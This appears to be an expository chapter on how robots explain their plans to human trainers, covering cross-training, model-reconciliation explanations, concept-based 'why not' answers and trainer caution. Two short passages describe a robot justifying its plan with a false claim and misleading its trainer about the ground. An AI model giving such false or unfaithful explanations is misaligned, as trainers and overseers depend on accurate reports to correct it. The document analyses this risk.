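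After training, participants marked what they wanted Abbie to do at each stage of the job. Abbie's policy matched 96% of these choices on average in the cross-training group and 75% in the other (p < 0.01). Cross-training also made Abbie's predictions of the person's next action more certain among the 28 people whose preferences stayed the same. Participants then did the job with the real robot and rated their trust in Abbie to do the right thing at the right time. The average rating was 3.84 out of 5 in the cross-training group and 2.82 in the other.

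Nikolaidis and Shah compared how smoothly the teams worked among the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one. With cross-training, the person and robot were both in motion for 5.44 seconds, 71% longer than the 3.18 seconds in the group that gave ratings. People who cross-trained spent 7.19 seconds waiting for the robot, compared with 10.17 seconds in the ratings group. The paper reports this as a 41% decrease, but it is a 29% decrease, because 41% is how much longer the ratings group waited.

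It's hard to know how much of this came from people understanding the robot better. Someone who takes over the drilling is also giving a demonstration, and Nikolaidis and Shah acknowledge the resemblance. The role-swapping group therefore gave Abbie more informative input than the other group did. A fairer test of role-swapping would let both groups demonstrate the drilling.

The person and Abbie also described the workbench in the same way, by which screws were in place and which were drilled. They had to agree on who should do what and when, but they didn't need to agree on which details mattered. In the locked house, a person could take the robot's role by steering it through a simulation. If the simulation included the battery, a person who steered the robot straight to the door would find out about the battery when the robot ran out of charge.

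### Explaining the detour to the charger

Suppose the robot has learned to visit the dock, and its owner wants to know why it doesn't go straight to the door. Most of what the robot knows about the house wouldn't help answer that. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot look for the smallest set of facts that would make its plan sensible to the owner.

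They write both models in PDDL, the language of actions, preconditions and effects. Let M_H be the person's model and π* the robot's plan, which is the cheapest in the robot's own model. An explanation changes some facts in M_H to match the robot's model and produces an updated model M̂. The smallest complete explanation solves

$$\min_{\widehat M}\;\big|\widehat M\,\Delta\,M_H\big|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi^*,\widehat M)=\min_{\pi}C(\pi,\widehat M)$$

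where Δ picks out the facts on which two models differ, and C is the cost of a plan. The condition means that once the person accepts the new facts, no other plan looks cheaper than the robot's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction (2024)*, a book on such methods, defines an explanation in the same way.

Suppose each action costs 1 and the robot's plan is to pick up the red key, charge, open the door and go to the destination. The owner's model is wrong about five facts:

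- The robot needs a charge to reach the destination.
- Its battery is empty at the start, though the owner assumes it's full.
- It can't return to the dock after opening the door.
- Only the red key fits.
- The door shuts behind the robot.

| What the robot tells the owner | Cheapest plan in the owner's updated model | Does the detour make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Key, door, destination (cost 3) | No |
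| Reaching the destination takes a charge | Key, door, destination (cost 3), because the battery seems full | No |
| The battery is empty | Key, door, destination (cost 3), because nothing seems to need a charge | No |
| Both of these facts | Key, dock, door, destination (cost 4) | Yes |

Two of the five facts are enough for the explanation. The robot doesn't have to mention the key's colour, because picking up the red key is no harder than picking up another. If a blue key were nearer, the owner would wonder why the robot walked past it, and the explanation would need to include the colour as a third fact.

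The owner still has some false beliefs after this explanation. In the owner's updated model, opening the door first and charging afterwards also costs 4, so the owner might tell the next robot to do that, and it would get stuck. An explanation that is complete for one plan may therefore leave out facts that matter for teaching.

A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives. Its "tuck" action does both. If a person expects Fetch to drive off immediately, the robot only has to explain that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered body, they will expect a separate action to lower it, and the plan will look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation avoids this by saying that driving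 requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it.

In computer tests, the researchers created "human" models by deleting random parts of the robot's model. In four problems about stacking blocks, with ten differences between the models, the smallest explanations contained only two or three facts. In a delivery task with five differences, they contained four or five, so little could be left out. Searching for the smallest explanation becomes slow as the models differ more. In one of the block problems, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

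No people took part in these tests, and the method makes strong assumptions. The robot has to know the person's model, and the person has to find the optimal plan in it without error. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner knows the battery is empty, it will say only that the journey requires a charged battery, and the detour will still look pointless. There may also be more than one shortest explanation. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making (2020)* cites a study in which users valued such equivalent explanations differently.

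Requiring every change to match the robot's model also keeps the explanation honest. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a robot could justify its plan with claims it has recorded as false. Saying "The door is stuck until noon" might satisfy the owner as well as the truth about the battery, but it would make the owner a worse teacher.

A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what people expect. That works when the expected plan is only a little slower, but it fails in the locked house. Leahy and Siu suggest working out in advance where a robot will break people's expectations, such as the expectation that it will move efficiently towards its goal, and telling users why. They haven't yet tested this procedure in a design project.

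### Answering "why not?" in the person's words

Model reconciliation assumes that the robot already has facts like "the battery is empty" to use in its explanations. A neural network may have only long lists of numbers. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) shows how to produce explanations for such a network.

The person supplies a list of concepts, and the researchers train a classifier for each one to recognise whether it holds in a given state. The person then asks why the agent didn't follow a different plan. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent jumps over a skull, and the person asks why it didn't simply walk left. The system tries the alternative in the agent's own model of the game. If an action fails, it looks for a missing precondition:

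1. It lists all the concepts that are absent at the point of failure.
2. It samples similar states in which the same action succeeds.
3. Whenever the action succeeds without one of the listed concepts, it crosses that concept off.

In the skull example, "no skull on the left" remains on the list, so the system explains that the agent can move left only if no skull is there. If the alternative works but has a higher cost, the system instead looks for concepts that give an action a high cost. In a modified version of the game, attacking the skull has a cost of at least 500, compared with 20 for the agent's whole plan.

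Suppose the owner of the locked house asks why the robot didn't go straight through the door, and the owner's concepts don't include the battery. At the point of failure, the only absent concepts are "lamp on" and "near the dock". The robot can reach the destination without either, so the system crosses off both. The empty list means that the owner's vocabulary can't explain the failure. The system can't identify the missing concept, but it can show the owner that one is missing. If the owner then adds "battery charged", the system will find the right answer.

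A concept can pass the test without being a precondition. Suppose a concept has a 50% chance of being a precondition and is present in ten successful samples. If it normally holds in half of all states, ten such samples would be an unlikely coincidence, and the probability rises to 99.9%. If it normally holds in 90% of states, the probability rises only to 74%. In one of the *Montezuma's Revenge* tests, the system identified the correct precondition but assigned it a probability of only 51% for this reason.

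In one of the user studies, 19 of 20 graduate students found it more useful to be told the missing precondition than to be told which action failed. For explanations of cost, 16 of 20 preferred the version with concepts. Another study used a puzzle in which players push a box to a target but must first turn on a switch. When players made an invalid move, they saw either the missing precondition or an image highlighting the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. Players who saw the precondition solved the puzzle in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw the image.

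The speed difference is large, but "the switch must be on" almost gives away the solution. The highlighted region included the switch in every image, but players still had to guess what to do with it. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 60 participants because they didn't report looking at the explanation. The results show that a fact in words can teach people about a task faster than a highlighted picture. Participants solved the puzzle themselves and didn't teach an agent, so the study doesn't show whether they would have become better teachers.

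Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, make a general case for this kind of interface. They leave open whether an AI system needs symbols to think, but argue that a system that works with people has to translate into symbols because people can't manage without them. This would apply to advice as well as explanations. For example, an owner who has learned the robot's word for a charged battery can use it in the next instruction.

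### True, but not the reason

The translation may describe a process the agent doesn't use. Suppose a robot always had an empty battery during training and learned to visit the dock whenever it picked up the red key. Sreedharan and colleagues' method would correctly find that reaching the destination requires a charged battery. The owner would then expect the robot to skip the dock when its battery is full, but it would still go there after picking up the red key.

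Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the agent makes sound decisions from its model of the task. They also warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily feed the user's confirmation bias. Their probabilities address part of the problem by measuring how likely it is that a concept affects an action's success or cost, but they don't measure whether the agent's choice depended on that concept. To find that out, someone would have to change the battery level and see whether the robot changes its route, much as Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible in Pong.

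How much this matters depends on what the person wants to do with the explanation. Someone describing the house to another robot needs to know that the journey requires a charge, regardless of why this robot went to the dock. Someone predicting what this robot will do in a different house needs to know the real reason it went. A trainer often needs both, because correcting a robot well requires some idea of the task and of what the robot has learned so far.

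### Can't the trainer just watch?

Perhaps people don't need to be shown what the robot represents, because they can see what it does. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* notes that Sophie's trainers adapted to her by watching what she did, and nobody had to explain the learning algorithm to them.

Watching the robot works best when a false belief leads to a visible surprise with an obvious cause. The battery is a harder case because an owner who sees the robot stop inside the door may blame a faulty motor. If the robot has already learned to charge, it never stops, and the owner sees only an unexplained detour. People can also see unrepresentative behavior, so Dandekar and colleagues' advice to show trainers representative clips applies here.

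A cautious trainer may also prevent the action that would correct their belief, as Shaheen and colleagues argue in their 2026 trial about slippery ground. Suppose a trainer thinks there's a 50% chance that the ground is slippery, and that if it is, the robot will fall on one trip in five. Walking along the edge saves 2 points of reward, and a fall loses 50. The expected loss from falls is 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 5 points per trip, more than the 2 saved, so the trainer keeps the robot away. After watching seven trips without a fall, the trainer would put the chance of slippery ground at 17%, and the expected loss would drop to 1.7, less than the 2 saved. But the trainer never allows the first trip, so the estimate stays at 50%.

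A trainer who makes the opposite mistake and trusts the ground too much learns more quickly, because they let the robot walk along the edge and a single fall shows that the ground isn't safe. Watching the robot therefore tends to correct overconfidence but not excessive caution.

A simulation or a recording could show a cautious trainer the seven trips at no risk. The robot could also tell the trainer that the ground is stable. In the 2026 trial, a short text changed people's feedback without any demonstration that it was true, so a robot with a wrong model of the ground could mislead its trainer in the same way.
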